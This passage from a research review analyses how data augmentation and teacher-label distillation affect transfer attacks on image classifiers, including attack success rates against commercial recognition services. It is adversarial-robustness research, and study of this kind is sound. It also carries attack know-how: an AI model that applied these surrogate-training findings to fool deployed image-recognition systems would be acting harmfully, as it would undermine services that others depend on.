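| ResNet-18 surrogate's training | Three undefended targets | Six defended targets | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.5 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| CutMix, area-weighted labels | 66.1 | 44.9 | 52.0 |
| CutMix, teacher labels | 88.8 | 73.0 | 78.3 |

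Replacing the area-weighted labels with teacher labels raised the success rate against every target by 18.4 to 30.9 points. These gains far exceed the few points by which retraining usually changes a success rate. The teacher was a separate ResNet-18, so the surrogate had no access to the targets' outputs.

Surrogates trained on CutMix images with teacher labels also outperformed standard ones under a simpler attack that only adds momentum to iterated FGSM. With ResNet-18, the average success rate was 57.7%, compared with 40.0% for standard training. Under TI-DI-MI-TG, the rate rose from 60.0% to 79.6% for DenseNet-121 and from 50.9% to 60.8% for MobileNetV2. However, Dingcheng Yang and colleagues report surrogates with area-weighted labels only for ResNet-18, so the direct comparison of labels covers one architecture and one attack.

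### What area-weighted labels leave out

Dingcheng Yang and colleagues argue that a surrogate transfers well when it has learned what makes an image resemble each class, including the wrong ones. ImageNet has many dog breeds, and a photograph of a papillon shares features with a chihuahua. A photograph may also contain several objects, such as a cat on a pillow. Training on a single correct label pushes the network to ignore these shared features and additional objects. An area-weighted label has the same problem because it covers only the classes of the two source images.

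The cross-entropy loss shows how much each kind of label constrains the surrogate. Let $z_k$ be the surrogate's output for class $k$ before conversion to probabilities. The loss is lowest when the surrogate's probabilities equal the label, which for any two classes $j$ and $k$ with non-zero label weights $q_j$ and $q_k$ requires

$$z_j - z_k = \log\frac{q_j}{q_k}.$$

Training on a mixed label of 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog fixes the difference between the cat and dog logits at $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Every other class has weight zero, so training pushes those logits down without limit and in no particular order. A label from a teacher model gives every class some weight, so it fixes all the differences. On ImageNet, there are 999 independent differences per image, and the mixed label fixes only one.

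The two kinds of label also differ in confidence. If a CutMix patch covers a quarter of a cat picture but contains only the lawn behind a dog, an area-weighted label still assigns 25% to "dog", while a teacher might assign nearly all the probability to "cat". When the source images belong to different classes and $\lambda$ is uniform, the largest entry in an area-weighted label is $\max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$, which is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and exceeds 0.9 for only a fifth of such images.

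To see what a teacher does, Dingcheng Yang and colleagues ran a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 training images. It was nearly certain about almost all of them. On 50,000 CutMix versions, it was clearly less certain about only about 40% of the images. Teacher labels are therefore often more confident than area-weighted ones, so their advantage can't come simply from being softer.

Switching to teacher labels adds information about the other classes and also replaces the area shares with more plausible confidences, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes matters.

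### Teacher labels with and without CutMix

On CIFAR-10, teacher labels hardly helped until CutMix was added. Dingcheng Yang and colleagues crafted perturbations for 1,000 images with one-step FGSM at 16/255. All the target models had standard training. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Surrogate and target | Standard training | Teacher labels, unmixed images | Teacher labels, CutMix images |
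|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121 | 73.0 | 74.1 | 90.7 |
| ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | 70.0 | 68.2 | 87.8 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-18 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 72.2 |
| DenseNet-121 to MobileNetV2 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 88.4 |
| MobileNetV2 to ResNet-18 | 38.2 | 41.3 | 64.2 |
| MobileNetV2 to DenseNet-121 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 85.7 |

Teacher labels alone changed success by between −1.8 and 3.1 points, which could be chance. Adding CutMix then raised it by 16.6 to 26.0 points. This fits the confidence measurements. On unmixed CIFAR-10 images, the teacher's labels are almost the same as the dataset's own, so they add little information. Mixed images are less like the teacher's training data, and its probabilities for them are more informative.

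The effect of CutMix images therefore depends on their labels. Training on them with area-weighted labels produced a worse ImageNet surrogate than standard training did, but using teacher labels instead improved surrogates on both datasets. Mixup and Cutout images with teacher labels also improved surrogates on ImageNet. So the lost transfer can't be split into one fixed amount due to the images and another due to the labels.

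The CIFAR-10 experiment has no surrogate trained on CutMix images with area-weighted labels. Yechao Zhang and colleagues found that CutMix greatly reduced transfer on CIFAR-10, but they used a different attack and training recipe, so comparing their result with these figures would not isolate the effect of the labels.

### Cutout changes the images, label smoothing the labels

Yechao Zhang and colleagues separate the effect of the images from that of the labels in a different way. They trained surrogates with Cutout, which blanks out part of an image but keeps its label, and with label smoothing, which keeps the image but softens its label.

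On CIFAR-10, the weakest Cutout setting tested removes a region of at most 8 by 8 pixels, and the strongest at most 24 by 24, or 56% of the image. Label smoothing with strength $s$ and $m$ classes assigns $1-s$ to the correct class and $s/(m-1)$ to each of the others. With ten classes, $s = 0.1$ gives the correct class 0.9 and each other class about 0.011, while $s = 0.5$ gives them 0.5 and about 0.056.

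The table shows untargeted success rates (%) at 8/255 against the ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10 and the DenseNet-121 target on ImageNette.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | ImageNette, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9 | 62.9 | 42.7 |
| Cutout, weak | 78.7 | 62.4 | 40.5 |
| Cutout, strong | 63.9 | 49.5 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing (0.1) | 47.5 | 54.3 | 14.7 |
| Label smoothing (0.5) | 50.7 | 51.1 | 10.2 |
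| Mixup (0.9) | 31.3 | 33.8 | 12.0 |
| CutMix (0.9) | 19.5 | 21.9 | 9.3 |

Under PGD, softening the labels does much more damage than removing pixels. On CIFAR-10, even the mildest label smoothing lowers success by 32.4 points, twice the 16.0 points lost with the strongest Cutout. On ImageNette, strong label smoothing reduces transfer about as much as heavy CutMix does. Lower accuracy can't explain these losses, because the CIFAR-10 surrogate with strong label smoothing classified 94.35% of test images correctly, almost the same as the standard surrogate's 94.40%.

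Cutout has a similar result on ImageNet. Dingcheng Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 surrogate with a fixed 112 by 112 mask, which covers a quarter of a 224 by 224 image. Attacks made with it had an average success rate of 58.4%, 2.0 points below the standard surrogate, while Mixup lowered the rate by 6.9 points and CutMix by 8.4. A difference as small as 2.0 points could come from random variation between training runs.

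With AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 results don't show any difference between changing images and changing labels. Transfer success is 49.5% from the strong Cutout surrogate and 54.3% and 51.1% from the two label-smoothing surrogates, with error bars of 5 to 9 points. Part of the change from the PGD results comes from AutoAttack's lower success on the standard and Cutout surrogates. If the attacker uses whichever attack works better on each surrogate, label smoothing lowers success by 25.6 or 28.8 points and strong Cutout lowers it by 16.0. Label smoothing still does more harm, but by a smaller margin than with PGD alone.

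### How much of the mixing loss could softer labels explain?

Label smoothing is a good match for the labels of Mixup and CutMix once the mixed images are taken away, even though it spreads the remaining weight over every wrong class and an area-weighted label does not.

Suppose an attacker generates Mixup or CutMix labels in the usual way but trains on the main source image unmixed. With $\lambda$ drawn uniformly, the main image's share averages 0.75. The remaining 0.25 goes to the class of a randomly chosen partner, and over many draws it spreads evenly across the ten classes. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the expected loss depends only on the average label. That label gives the correct class

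$$0.75 + \frac{0.25}{10} = 0.775$$

and each other class 0.025, which is label smoothing with $s = 0.225$. At a mixing probability of 0.9, where a tenth of the images keep their original labels, $s$ falls to about 0.2. This ignores the trimming of CutMix patches at the image border, which would raise it slightly, because trimming brings the largest patches closer to half the image.

The table's two label-smoothing strengths, 0.1 and 0.5, lie on either side of 0.2. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, they reduce transfer by 32.4 and 29.2 points, compared with 48.6 for heavy Mixup and 60.4 for heavy CutMix. Softer labels alone could therefore cause a drop about 60% to 67% as large as Mixup's and about half as large as CutMix's. On ImageNette, label smoothing reduces transfer by 28.0 and 32.5 points, close to the 30.7 for heavy Mixup and 33.4 for heavy CutMix.

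Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, though, label smoothing reduces transfer by at most 11.8 points, while heavy Mixup reduces it by 29.1 and heavy CutMix by 41.0. Much of the loss from heavy Mixup and CutMix in this setting must therefore come from something other than softened labels. It could come from the mixed images or from the way labels and images vary together. Mixup and CutMix train the network to change its probabilities in proportion to the mixture, which label smoothing does not do.

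Cutout can't show whether the mixed images or the mixed labels do the harm, because it only blanks out part of an image. CutMix fills that part with a patch from another image, which may contain a complete second object. Cutout shows that hiding part of an image does relatively little harm, but adding features of another class could do more.

### A problem for the distribution-shift account

Yechao Zhang and colleagues proposed that augmentation lowers gradient similarity because the surrogate and target learn from different distributions. But a surrogate trained on CutMix images with teacher labels transfers better than a standard one, even though both its images and its labels differ from the targets' training data. An explanation based only on distribution shift doesn't predict this improvement.

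The result doesn't refute the hypothesis, which concerns gradient similarity and applies only when the shift is "large enough". Dingcheng Yang and colleagues measured neither gradient similarity nor smoothness. Their surrogate might have less similar gradients but be smooth enough to make up for it, as happens with some adversarially trained surrogates.

The hypothesis could also be narrowed to cover the result. Perhaps unusual training images do little harm as long as their labels match what a normally trained network would predict for them. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the outputs of the surrogate and the teacher for some class, and suppose that the two agree on an image $x$ and on its mixed version $x+d$. Then

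$$\int_0^1 \nabla g_S(x+td)\cdot d\,dt = g_S(x+d)-g_S(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla g_T(x+td)\cdot d\,dt .$$

The surrogate and teacher must therefore have the same average slope along the line between the two images. Training on many mixed images makes these slopes match in many directions. If the teacher's gradients resemble those of other normally trained networks, the surrogate's should too. Area-weighted labels impose different slopes, and there is no reason to expect a normally trained network to share them.

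This argument can explain at most part of the improvement. A perfect copy of the teacher would transfer only as well as the teacher. In the main ImageNet experiment, the teacher was the standard ResNet-18, with an average success rate of 60.4%. Copying it could recover the 8.4 points lost with ordinary CutMix, but not the further 17.9 points gained. The additional gain must come from some difference between the surrogate and its teacher.

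### Distillation may help for reasons of its own

Teacher labels score 26.3 points higher than area-weighted labels, and 17.9 of those points are above the level of standard training. These 17.9 points should not count as harm caused by area-weighted labels, because distillation can improve a surrogate without any mixing.

Dingcheng Yang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by training ResNet-18 surrogates on unmixed images with the blended label

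$$\tilde{y} = \beta\,q(x) + (1-\beta)\,y ,$$

where $q(x)$ is the teacher's label and $y$ the correct one. Average success rose with $\beta$ and was highest at $\beta = 1$, when the correct label had no direct influence. Adding CutMix raised it further. Teacher labels on their own therefore account for some of the 17.9 points on ImageNet, although they made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's greater complexity keeps the teacher's outputs from collapsing to near-certainty.

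Their experiments on face verification, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, separate the two contributions more clearly. In a dodging attack, the attacker alters one of two photographs of the same person so that the system no longer matches them. At a budget of 8/255 against the ArcFace system, dodging succeeded 77.4% of the time with the standard surrogate, 84.2% with teacher labels on unmixed images, and 90.3% with teacher labels and CutMix. For impersonation, where the attacker tries to make the system match two different people, the rates were 60.6%, 69.9% and 76.8%. Teacher labels alone accounted for slightly more than half of each gain.

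The choice of teacher also matters. For a ResNet-18 surrogate trained on ImageNet with CutMix, the average success rate was 71.9% with a DenseNet-121 teacher, 78.3% with a ResNet-18 and 81.6% with a MobileNetV2. This spread suggests that teacher labels do more than remove the harm done by area-weighted labels, since otherwise three competent teachers should have given similar results. DenseNet-121 was the worst teacher for all three surrogate architectures, even though it is usually the most accurate of the three on ImageNet. Dingcheng Yang and colleagues leave open what makes a good teacher. Even with DenseNet-121 as the teacher, the ResNet-18 surrogate's success rate was almost 20 points higher than with area-weighted labels.

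Cui and colleagues had earlier trained surrogates on the averaged outputs of several teachers and thought the method worked because it imitated an attack on several models at once. That explanation can't account for an improvement from a single teacher. Distillation might instead smooth out peculiarities of the teacher that other networks don't share, but nobody has tested this on these surrogates.

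### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to train a surrogate on CutMix images without softening the labels or using a teacher. Each mixed image would keep the single label of the picture that covers most of it. The patches could be limited to a quarter of the image to keep those labels reasonable. This surrogate would be compared with two others, one given standard training and one trained on the same mixed images with area-weighted labels.

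If the surrogate trained with single labels transferred as well as the standard one, the area-weighted labels would be causing the drop in transfer. If it transferred as badly as the surrogate trained with area-weighted labels, the mixed images would be enough to cause the drop. An intermediate result would show that both matter. The experiment involves no distillation, so a benefit from a teacher model couldn't be mistaken for the removal of harm.

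Training another surrogate on modified teacher labels could show what makes teacher labels useful. The modified labels would keep the teacher's probabilities for the two source classes, rescaled to add up to 1, and set every other class to zero. This would preserve the teacher's estimate of how much each source contributes but remove information about resemblance to other classes. If transfer stayed high, the main benefit of teacher labels would be more plausible proportions, and the emphasis that Dingcheng Yang and colleagues place on other classes would be misplaced.

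### How the teacher-trained surrogate performs in a 2026 benchmark

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of transfer attacks, tested the dark surrogate model on 1,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16/255. The average success rate across the 13 targets (four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences) was 58.3%.

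The benchmark's basic momentum attack on a ResNet-50 averaged a 38.3% success rate, but this includes 99.9% against the ResNet-50 itself, which isn't a transfer result. Without that target, the averages are 56.3% for the dark surrogate model and 33.1% for the basic attack. The dark surrogate model did better against all 12 remaining targets. Its lead was 38.6 points against VGG16 but only 4.4 against an adversarially trained network.

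This supports the original finding that the method produces a good surrogate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The dark surrogate model is a separately trained network, so the comparison may also reflect differences in architecture or training. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights trained with stronger augmentation. If their ResNet-50 had such weights, it may have been a weak baseline. The benchmark also has no surrogate trained on CutMix images with area-weighted labels, so it doesn't replicate the central comparison of 52.0% and 78.3%.

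Several newer methods that modify the surrogate do better. One, Model Alignment, fine-tunes an existing surrogate to bring its predictions closer to those of a second, independently trained network. It averages 63.6% with the ResNet-50 left out, about 7 points more than the dark surrogate model. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method uses no mixed images, so its success is further evidence that learning from another network's predictions can improve transfer by itself.

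## Does the loss persist whatever the target model is?

Surrogates trained with Mixup or CutMix transfer worse than standard ones even against targets trained the same way. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples from a standard surrogate fooled a Mixup-trained target 69.3% of the time, compared with 54.4% for those from a Mixup surrogate. The loss also appears on Baidu's and Alibaba's commercial image recognition services, but on Amazon's it is too small to distinguish from chance. Since mixing also reduced transfer to defended ImageNet targets, the loss probably doesn't depend on the target having had standard training.

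### Targets trained with Mixup or CutMix

If surrogates work best when they resemble the target, a Mixup surrogate should do well against a Mixup target. Yechao Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 surrogates and VGG16 targets. The table gives untargeted success rates in percent. In each range, the lower figure is for a mixing probability of 0.9 and the higher for 0.1.

| Surrogate's training | Standard target | Mixup target | CutMix target |
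|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4 | 69.3 | 79.5 |
| Mixup | 27.6 to 49.1 | 54.4 | not reported |
| CutMix | 15.7 to 37.6 | not reported | 54.6 |

The figures for the standard target are at a budget of 8/255. The researchers don't state the budget for the Mixup and CutMix targets, but it was almost certainly the same. Their best surrogate, which combined sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) with a penalty on the outputs' gradients, fooled a standard VGG16 70.1% of the time at 4/255, 96.6% at 8/255 and 99.9% at 16/255. Its rates against the Mixup and CutMix targets were 94.5% and 97.6%, which fit only the 8/255 budget.

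They also don't state how heavily they mixed the training images for the surrogate and target in each matched pair. Whatever the strength, matching seems to reduce the loss without removing it. Compared with a standard surrogate, a Mixup surrogate loses 14.8 points against a Mixup target and between 22.3 and 43.8 points against a standard target. The corresponding losses for CutMix are 24.9 points and between 33.8 and 55.7 points. The matched results have no error bars, but the error bars for these surrogates against a standard VGG16 were at most 3.5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the remaining losses.

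Targeted attacks show the same pattern. Against the Mixup target, the success rate was 37.5% with a standard surrogate and 15.8% with a Mixup one. Against the CutMix target, it was 42.4% with a standard surrogate and 14.2% with a CutMix one. The Mixup surrogate's success rate against the Mixup target was therefore 42% of the standard surrogate's, a fraction no higher than that of a lightly mixed surrogate against a standard VGG16.

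Matching helps much more with adversarial training. Against two adversarially trained targets, switching from a standard surrogate to a matched one raised untargeted success from 51.3% to 77.0% and from 22.5% to 69.6%. For Cutout, matching made little difference (76.3% and 79.1%). For label smoothing, it lowered success from 72.3% to 46.7%.

Surrogates trained with Mixup, CutMix or label smoothing, which all soften the training labels, do worse than a standard surrogate even against a matched target. Adversarial training and Cutout keep a single label for each image, and their surrogates do at least as well as a standard one in untargeted attacks. This agrees with the earlier evidence that softening the labels does more harm than changing the images. The pattern is less consistent in targeted attacks, where the Cutout surrogate also did somewhat worse than the standard one against its matched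 target (32.9% compared with 38.8%).

### More similar gradients but less transfer

The matched pairs count against the idea that low gradient similarity explains the loss. Yechao Zhang and colleagues measured gradient similarity for the same combinations of training methods. The next table lists these similarities with the untargeted success rates in percent. It also includes two surrogates trained with gradient penalties, one of them with a penalty on the gradient of the training loss with respect to the network's weights.

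| Surrogate's training | Similarity to Mixup target | Success against Mixup target | Similarity to CutMix target | Success against CutMix target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.038 | 69.3 | 0.056 | 79.5 |
| Same as the target's | 0.160 | 54.4 | 0.064 | 54.6 |
| Weight-gradient penalty | 0.049 | 82.7 | 0.043 | 86.9 |
| SAM and output-gradient penalty | 0.073 | 94.5 | 0.064 | 97.6 |

The Mixup surrogate's gradients are about four times as similar to the Mixup target's gradients as the standard surrogate's are, but its attacks succeed 15 percentage points less often. The CutMix and SAM surrogates have gradients equally similar to the CutMix target's, but their attack success rates against it differ by 43 points.

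The linear approximation can't explain this. Under that approximation, the rise in a given target's loss is proportional to gradient similarity, so a short step along the Mixup surrogate's gradient should raise the Mixup target's loss about four times as much as a step of the same length along the standard surrogate's gradient.

The failure may occur because the advantage disappears as the attack proceeds. Mixup mostly made CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, so the gradient at the original image may soon differ from the gradients later in the attack. The high success of the SAM surrogate fits this explanation, because SAM and the output-gradient penalty both make surrogates smoother. Alternatively, PGD may fail to fool the Mixup surrogate itself on some images, which the test used here would not count as successful transfers. The researchers don't give the mixing probability for either the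 similarities or the success rates, so the two sets of figures may also come from networks trained with different probabilities.

A single-step attack with a very small budget, such as 1/255, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the Mixup surrogate did better than the standard one in this test, the linear approximation would be accurate at the start of the attack, and the loss would come from later steps.

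For now, the matched pairs suggest that gradient direction explains only part of the loss. Some of the loss disappears when the target is also trained with Mixup, possibly because the two models' gradients are better aligned. The remaining 14.8 points can't be due to low gradient similarity at the original image, because the Mixup surrogate has the higher similarity there.

Similarity also fails to predict which of these targets a standard surrogate will fool. The surrogate's similarity to a VGG16 trained with label smoothing is 0.014, a tenth of its similarity to a standard VGG16, but the attack success rates are 72.3% on the label-smoothed target and 71.4% on the standard one. This is less of a problem for the linear approximation, because two targets can have gradients of different sizes and need different increases in loss before their predictions change.

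### Noise or a different direction?

The matched pairs also help show whether a Mixup surrogate's gradients differ from a standard target's because of noise or because Mixup training shifts them in a consistent new direction.

Suppose that noise is the only cause. On a given image, every network's gradient would then consist of one direction common to all networks plus noise unique to that network. The cosine between two networks' gradients would be the product of two numbers, one for each network, measuring how much of its gradient lies along the common direction. Writing $S(a,b)$ for the similarity between a surrogate with training $a$ and a target with training $b$, this gives

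$$S(\text{Mixup},\text{Mixup}) = \frac{S(\text{Mixup},\text{standard})\;S(\text{standard},\text{Mixup})}{S(\text{standard},\text{standard})} = \frac{0.035\times 0.038}{0.141}\approx 0.009 .$$

For Mixup, the measured value is 0.160, about 17 times the predicted value. For CutMix, the same calculation predicts 0.014, and the measured value is 0.064. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over many images, but the discrepancy is too large for that to explain, especially for Mixup. Two Mixup networks with different architectures appear to share gradient directions that standard networks mostly lack.

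The Mixup result supports the distribution-shift hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on the same distribution have more similar gradients. The CutMix result supports it less well. The gradients of two CutMix networks are more similar to each other than to those of a standard network, but their similarity is less than half the 0.141 between two standard networks. Training on the same kind of data is evidently not enough to align two networks' gradients closely.

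An attacker rarely knows how the target was trained, so Yechao Zhang and colleagues extend the hypothesis to the average over many kinds of target. They compared standard training, Cutout, CutMix, Mixup, label smoothing and adversarial training. The average similarity over these six targets is 0.086 for a standard surrogate, 0.051 for a Mixup surrogate and 0.035 for a CutMix surrogate. Apart from the target trained the same way, each mixing surrogate is less similar than the standard one to every target. An attacker who uses a Mixup or CutMix surrogate therefore gets worse-aligned gradients if the target was trained differently, and would do better with a standard surrogate even if the target was trained the same way.

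### Resistant targets and useful surrogates

The first transfer experiments with Mixup tested how well a Mixup network resists attack, which is different from how useful it is as a surrogate. Write $T(a,b)$ for the success rate when the surrogate has training $a$ and the target has training $b$. The cost of using a Mixup surrogate is

$$T(\text{standard},\text{standard})-T(\text{Mixup},\text{standard}),$$

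while the protection that a target gains from Mixup is

$$T(\text{standard},\text{standard})-T(\text{standard},\text{Mixup}).$$

Surrogate quality and target resistance do not determine each other. An attack can fail because a poor surrogate gives the attacker bad directions, or because a resistant target still answers correctly when the directions come from a good surrogate.

Hongyi Zhang and colleagues measured the second quantity on ImageNet in 2017. Perturbations from a standard surrogate produced error rates of 57.0% (one-step FGSM) and 57.3% (the ten-step version) on a standard ResNet-101 target. They applied the same perturbations to a ResNet-101 trained with Mixup. Comparing error rates, they found the Mixup network 25% more robust to the one-step attack and about 40% more robust to the ten-step one, which implies error rates of about 46% and 41%. Better accuracy explains little of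 this difference, because Mixup lowered a ResNet-101's error on ordinary images by only about one percentage point. The experiment had no Mixup surrogate, so it can't show whether perturbations from one would transfer.

Mixup gave the CIFAR-10 target much less protection. Adversarial examples from a standard surrogate fooled the Mixup-trained VGG16 69.3% of the time and a standard VGG16 71.4% of the time, a difference within the error bars. They succeeded 8.1 percentage points more often against the CutMix target than against the standard one. The two studies differ in dataset, architecture, attack and method of counting successes, any of which could explain why only one showed a clear benefit.

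*Manifold attack* (2020), which proposes an adversarial version of Mixup, also applied FGSM perturbations from a separately trained standard network to Mixup and CutMix targets. Mixup reduced the error on these images compared with standard training. A moderate version of the paper's own method had an error about 5 points lower than Mixup's and about 10 points lower than CutMix's. These rounded figures suggest that the CutMix target was about 5 points more vulnerable than the Mixup one, the same ordering as on the VGG16 targets, although CutMix usually gives the more accurate network.

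Other experiments attack a Mixup network through its own gradients, which can make it look more robust than it is. *Manifold Mixup* (2018), which extends mixing to a network's hidden layers, reports that a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under one-step FGSM was 36.3% without Mixup and 71.5% with ordinary Mixup. The paper's own method did better still against FGSM but did not significantly improve robustness to multi-step attacks such as PGD. The paper warns of gradient masking, in which a defence works only by making the gradient less informative. *Region Mixup* (2024), which mixes images region by region, tests robustness with FGSM and with a black-box attack limited to 100 queries. It omits PGD, arguing that such a strong attack makes any gains less relevant in practice.

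Gradient masking would help explain why Mixup networks can resist FGSM attacks computed from their own gradients but make poor surrogates, since an uninformative gradient hinders the attacker in both cases. It would give no protection against perturbations from a standard surrogate, which don't depend on the target's gradients. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, because standard surrogates fooled the Mixup target almost as often as the standard target. The ImageNet results suggest that Mixup can also provide some real resistance to transfer.

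### Commercial services

Commercial services are a more realistic test, because an outsider doesn't know their architecture or training data, or whether their developers used mixing. Yechao Zhang and colleagues used their ResNet-50 surrogates to perturb ImageNette photographs, then sent the photographs to services run by Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The table gives success rates in percent at 16/255.

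| Surrogate's training | Baidu, untargeted | Alibaba, untargeted | AWS, untargeted | Baidu, targeted | Alibaba, targeted | AWS, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.8 | 52.2 | 13.4 | 16.6 | 6.4 | 23.8 |
| Mixup | 39.6 | 33.8 | 10.8 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 23.8 |
| CutMix | 35.0 | 29.2 | 10.8 | 11.2 | 3.0 | 23.0 |

Mixup lowers untargeted success by 14.2 percentage points on Baidu and 18.4 on Alibaba, and CutMix lowers it by 18.8 and 23.0. At 8/255, the rates on Baidu are 30.0% for the standard surrogate, 20.4% for Mixup and 19.4% for CutMix. On Alibaba, they are 18.6% for the standard surrogate and 12.4% for both Mixup and CutMix. Across both budgets, both attack types and all three services, the Mixup and CutMix surrogates did worse than the standard one in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other.

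Every rate in these results is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests that each was measured on 500 images. With 500 images, the standard error of a difference between two surrogates is about 3 points on Baidu and Alibaba at 16/255, so the untargeted losses there are much larger than sampling error. On AWS the standard error is about 2 points, almost as large as the 2.6-point loss. These estimates don't include the variation from retraining a surrogate. The researchers don't state the mixing probabilities.

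Success is also measured differently here than in experiments with local targets. A service typically returns several labels with confidence scores, and its labels rarely match ImageNet's exactly. The scoring follows a method that *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) developed for these services, in which each ImageNet class is matched by hand to the labels a service might reasonably return. An untargeted attack succeeds if no sufficiently confident label fits the original class, and a targeted attack succeeds if any confident label fits the chosen class, even if a correct label is also present.

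This explains how the targeted rate on AWS can be higher than the untargeted one. The targeted rate for the standard surrogate also hardly changes with the budget, from 23.0% at 8/255 to 23.8% at 16/255. Many of these matches may therefore occur even without an effective perturbation. If so, the targeted results on AWS are weak evidence about the surrogates.

Some untargeted successes may not depend on the surrogate's gradients either. Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 (about 25/255), and repeated this until the image fooled a surrogate or they reached 1,000 attempts. Baidu misclassified 36.7% of the resulting images, and Alibaba 25.4%. The budget was larger than 16/255, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table. But if random noise also causes many errors at 16/255, the standard surrogate's gradients account for successes on fewer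 than half of the images on Baidu, and mixing removes a larger share of those successes than the raw rates suggest. Testing the same services on images with random noise at 16/255 would show how large this correction should be.

### The disagreement with Mao and colleagues

Yechao Zhang and colleagues present these results as contradicting Mao and colleagues' finding that augmentation did not correlate strongly with transfer to real services. But the two studies tested different kinds of augmentation.

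| | Mao and colleagues | Yechao Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Colour changes, flips, rotations, shifts and perspective changes | Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and label smoothing |
| Surrogates | ResNets of three depths, with and without pretraining | Pretrained ResNet-50 |
| Attacks | Nine, including FGSM and PGD | PGD |
| Budget | 0.1 (about 25/255) | 8/255 and 16/255 |
| Services | Google, AWS, Baidu and Alibaba | AWS, Baidu and Alibaba |

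None of the augmentations in Mao and colleagues' study combines two images or changes a label. A rotated image of a dog is still labelled "dog" with full certainty. If softened labels cause much of the loss from Mixup and CutMix, there is no reason to expect the same loss from flips and rotations.

Their estimate is fairly precise for the augmentations it covers. They fitted a linear regression to 648 combinations of surrogate, attack and service for ten ImageNet classes. Augmentation raised the untargeted success rate by 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.4 points. The average success rate over the four services was only about 14%, which limits how far it could fall. But eliminating a quarter of the successes, slightly less than Mixup eliminated on Baidu, would have lowered the rate by 3.5 points, well outside that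 interval.

The training procedure also limited the effect augmentation could have. Mao and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the pretrained surrogates, so augmentation couldn't change the features in the earlier layers. When they allowed the effect of augmentation to depend on the other settings, augmentation raised untargeted success by 1.4 points for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch but did not raise it for a pretrained one. The surrogates trained from scratch had only about 4,000 training images, too few to support strong conclusions about networks trained on a large dataset.

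They also studied gender classification on face photographs, where augmentation again had small effects, about one percentage point in each direction of misclassification. Combining augmentation with pretraining had different effects on the two tasks, and they concluded that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error. That is a reason to be cautious about extending the Mixup and CutMix results to other tasks, since the results on commercial services come from one surrogate architecture and ten classes of photographs.

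The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Flips, rotations and similar changes had little effect on transfer to these services, while Mixup and CutMix reduced it on at least two of them. Adding Mixup and CutMix surrogates to Mao and colleagues' design would test whether the loss holds across more attacks and on Google's service, where untargeted attacks had the highest average success rate of the four services.

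## Does it hold when the surrogate is a vision transformer or a modern pretrained network?

The effect may well hold, but the evidence is much weaker than for ResNets. Public vision transformers fine-tuned with Mixup make worse surrogates than versions trained without it. However, the two groups also differ in pretraining, other augmentation and optimiser, and changing the optimiser alone improves ResNet surrogates by at least as much as the gap between these groups. Newer weights for ordinary convolutional networks may also be worse surrogates, because their training recipes often soften the labels or mix the images.

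The controlled experiments can't settle this, because all their surrogates trained with ordinary Mixup or CutMix labels are ResNets.

### Two transformers, each with two training recipes

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them, whereas a convolutional network slides small filters across the image. A ViT has few built-in assumptions about how neighbouring pixels relate, so it is hard to train to high accuracy without large-scale pretraining and strong augmentation, which usually includes Mixup, CutMix or both.

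Earlier studies found that ViTs make worse surrogates than convolutional networks. Yechao Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training recipe may hurt ViTs' performance as surrogates. They tested this with four ImageNet classifiers from timm, a public library of pretrained models. Two are the standard ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which divide images into patches 16 and 32 pixels wide. The researchers say these were pretrained on a large dataset, then fine-tuned on ImageNet with Mixup and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes such as rotations and colour shifts. The other two have the same architectures but were trained from scratch with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).

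The attacks were plain PGD and DIM, which adds momentum and randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. Both were untargeted, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and were tested against six convolutional targets, some of them adversarially trained. The table gives accuracy and success rates in percent. The six-target averages are calculated from the individual results.

| Surrogate | Accuracy | DenseNet-121, PGD | Six targets, PGD | Six targets, DIM |
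|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, standard recipe | 84.5 | 37.6 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16, SAM from scratch | 80.2 | 69.9 | 60.6 | 88.0 |
| ViT-B/32, standard recipe | 80.7 | 35.7 | 39.3 | 65.8 |
| ViT-B/32, SAM from scratch | 73.7 | 55.8 | 55.0 | 73.3 |

Under PGD, attacks from the SAM versions of the surrogates succeeded more often against every target, by 10.9 to 32.3 percentage points. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, success against DenseNet-121 rose from 37.6% to 69.9%, although the surrogate's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.2%. The SAM versions also did better in every comparison under DIM, but for ViT-B/32 the difference was less than one point against two of the targets, which is too small to mean much.

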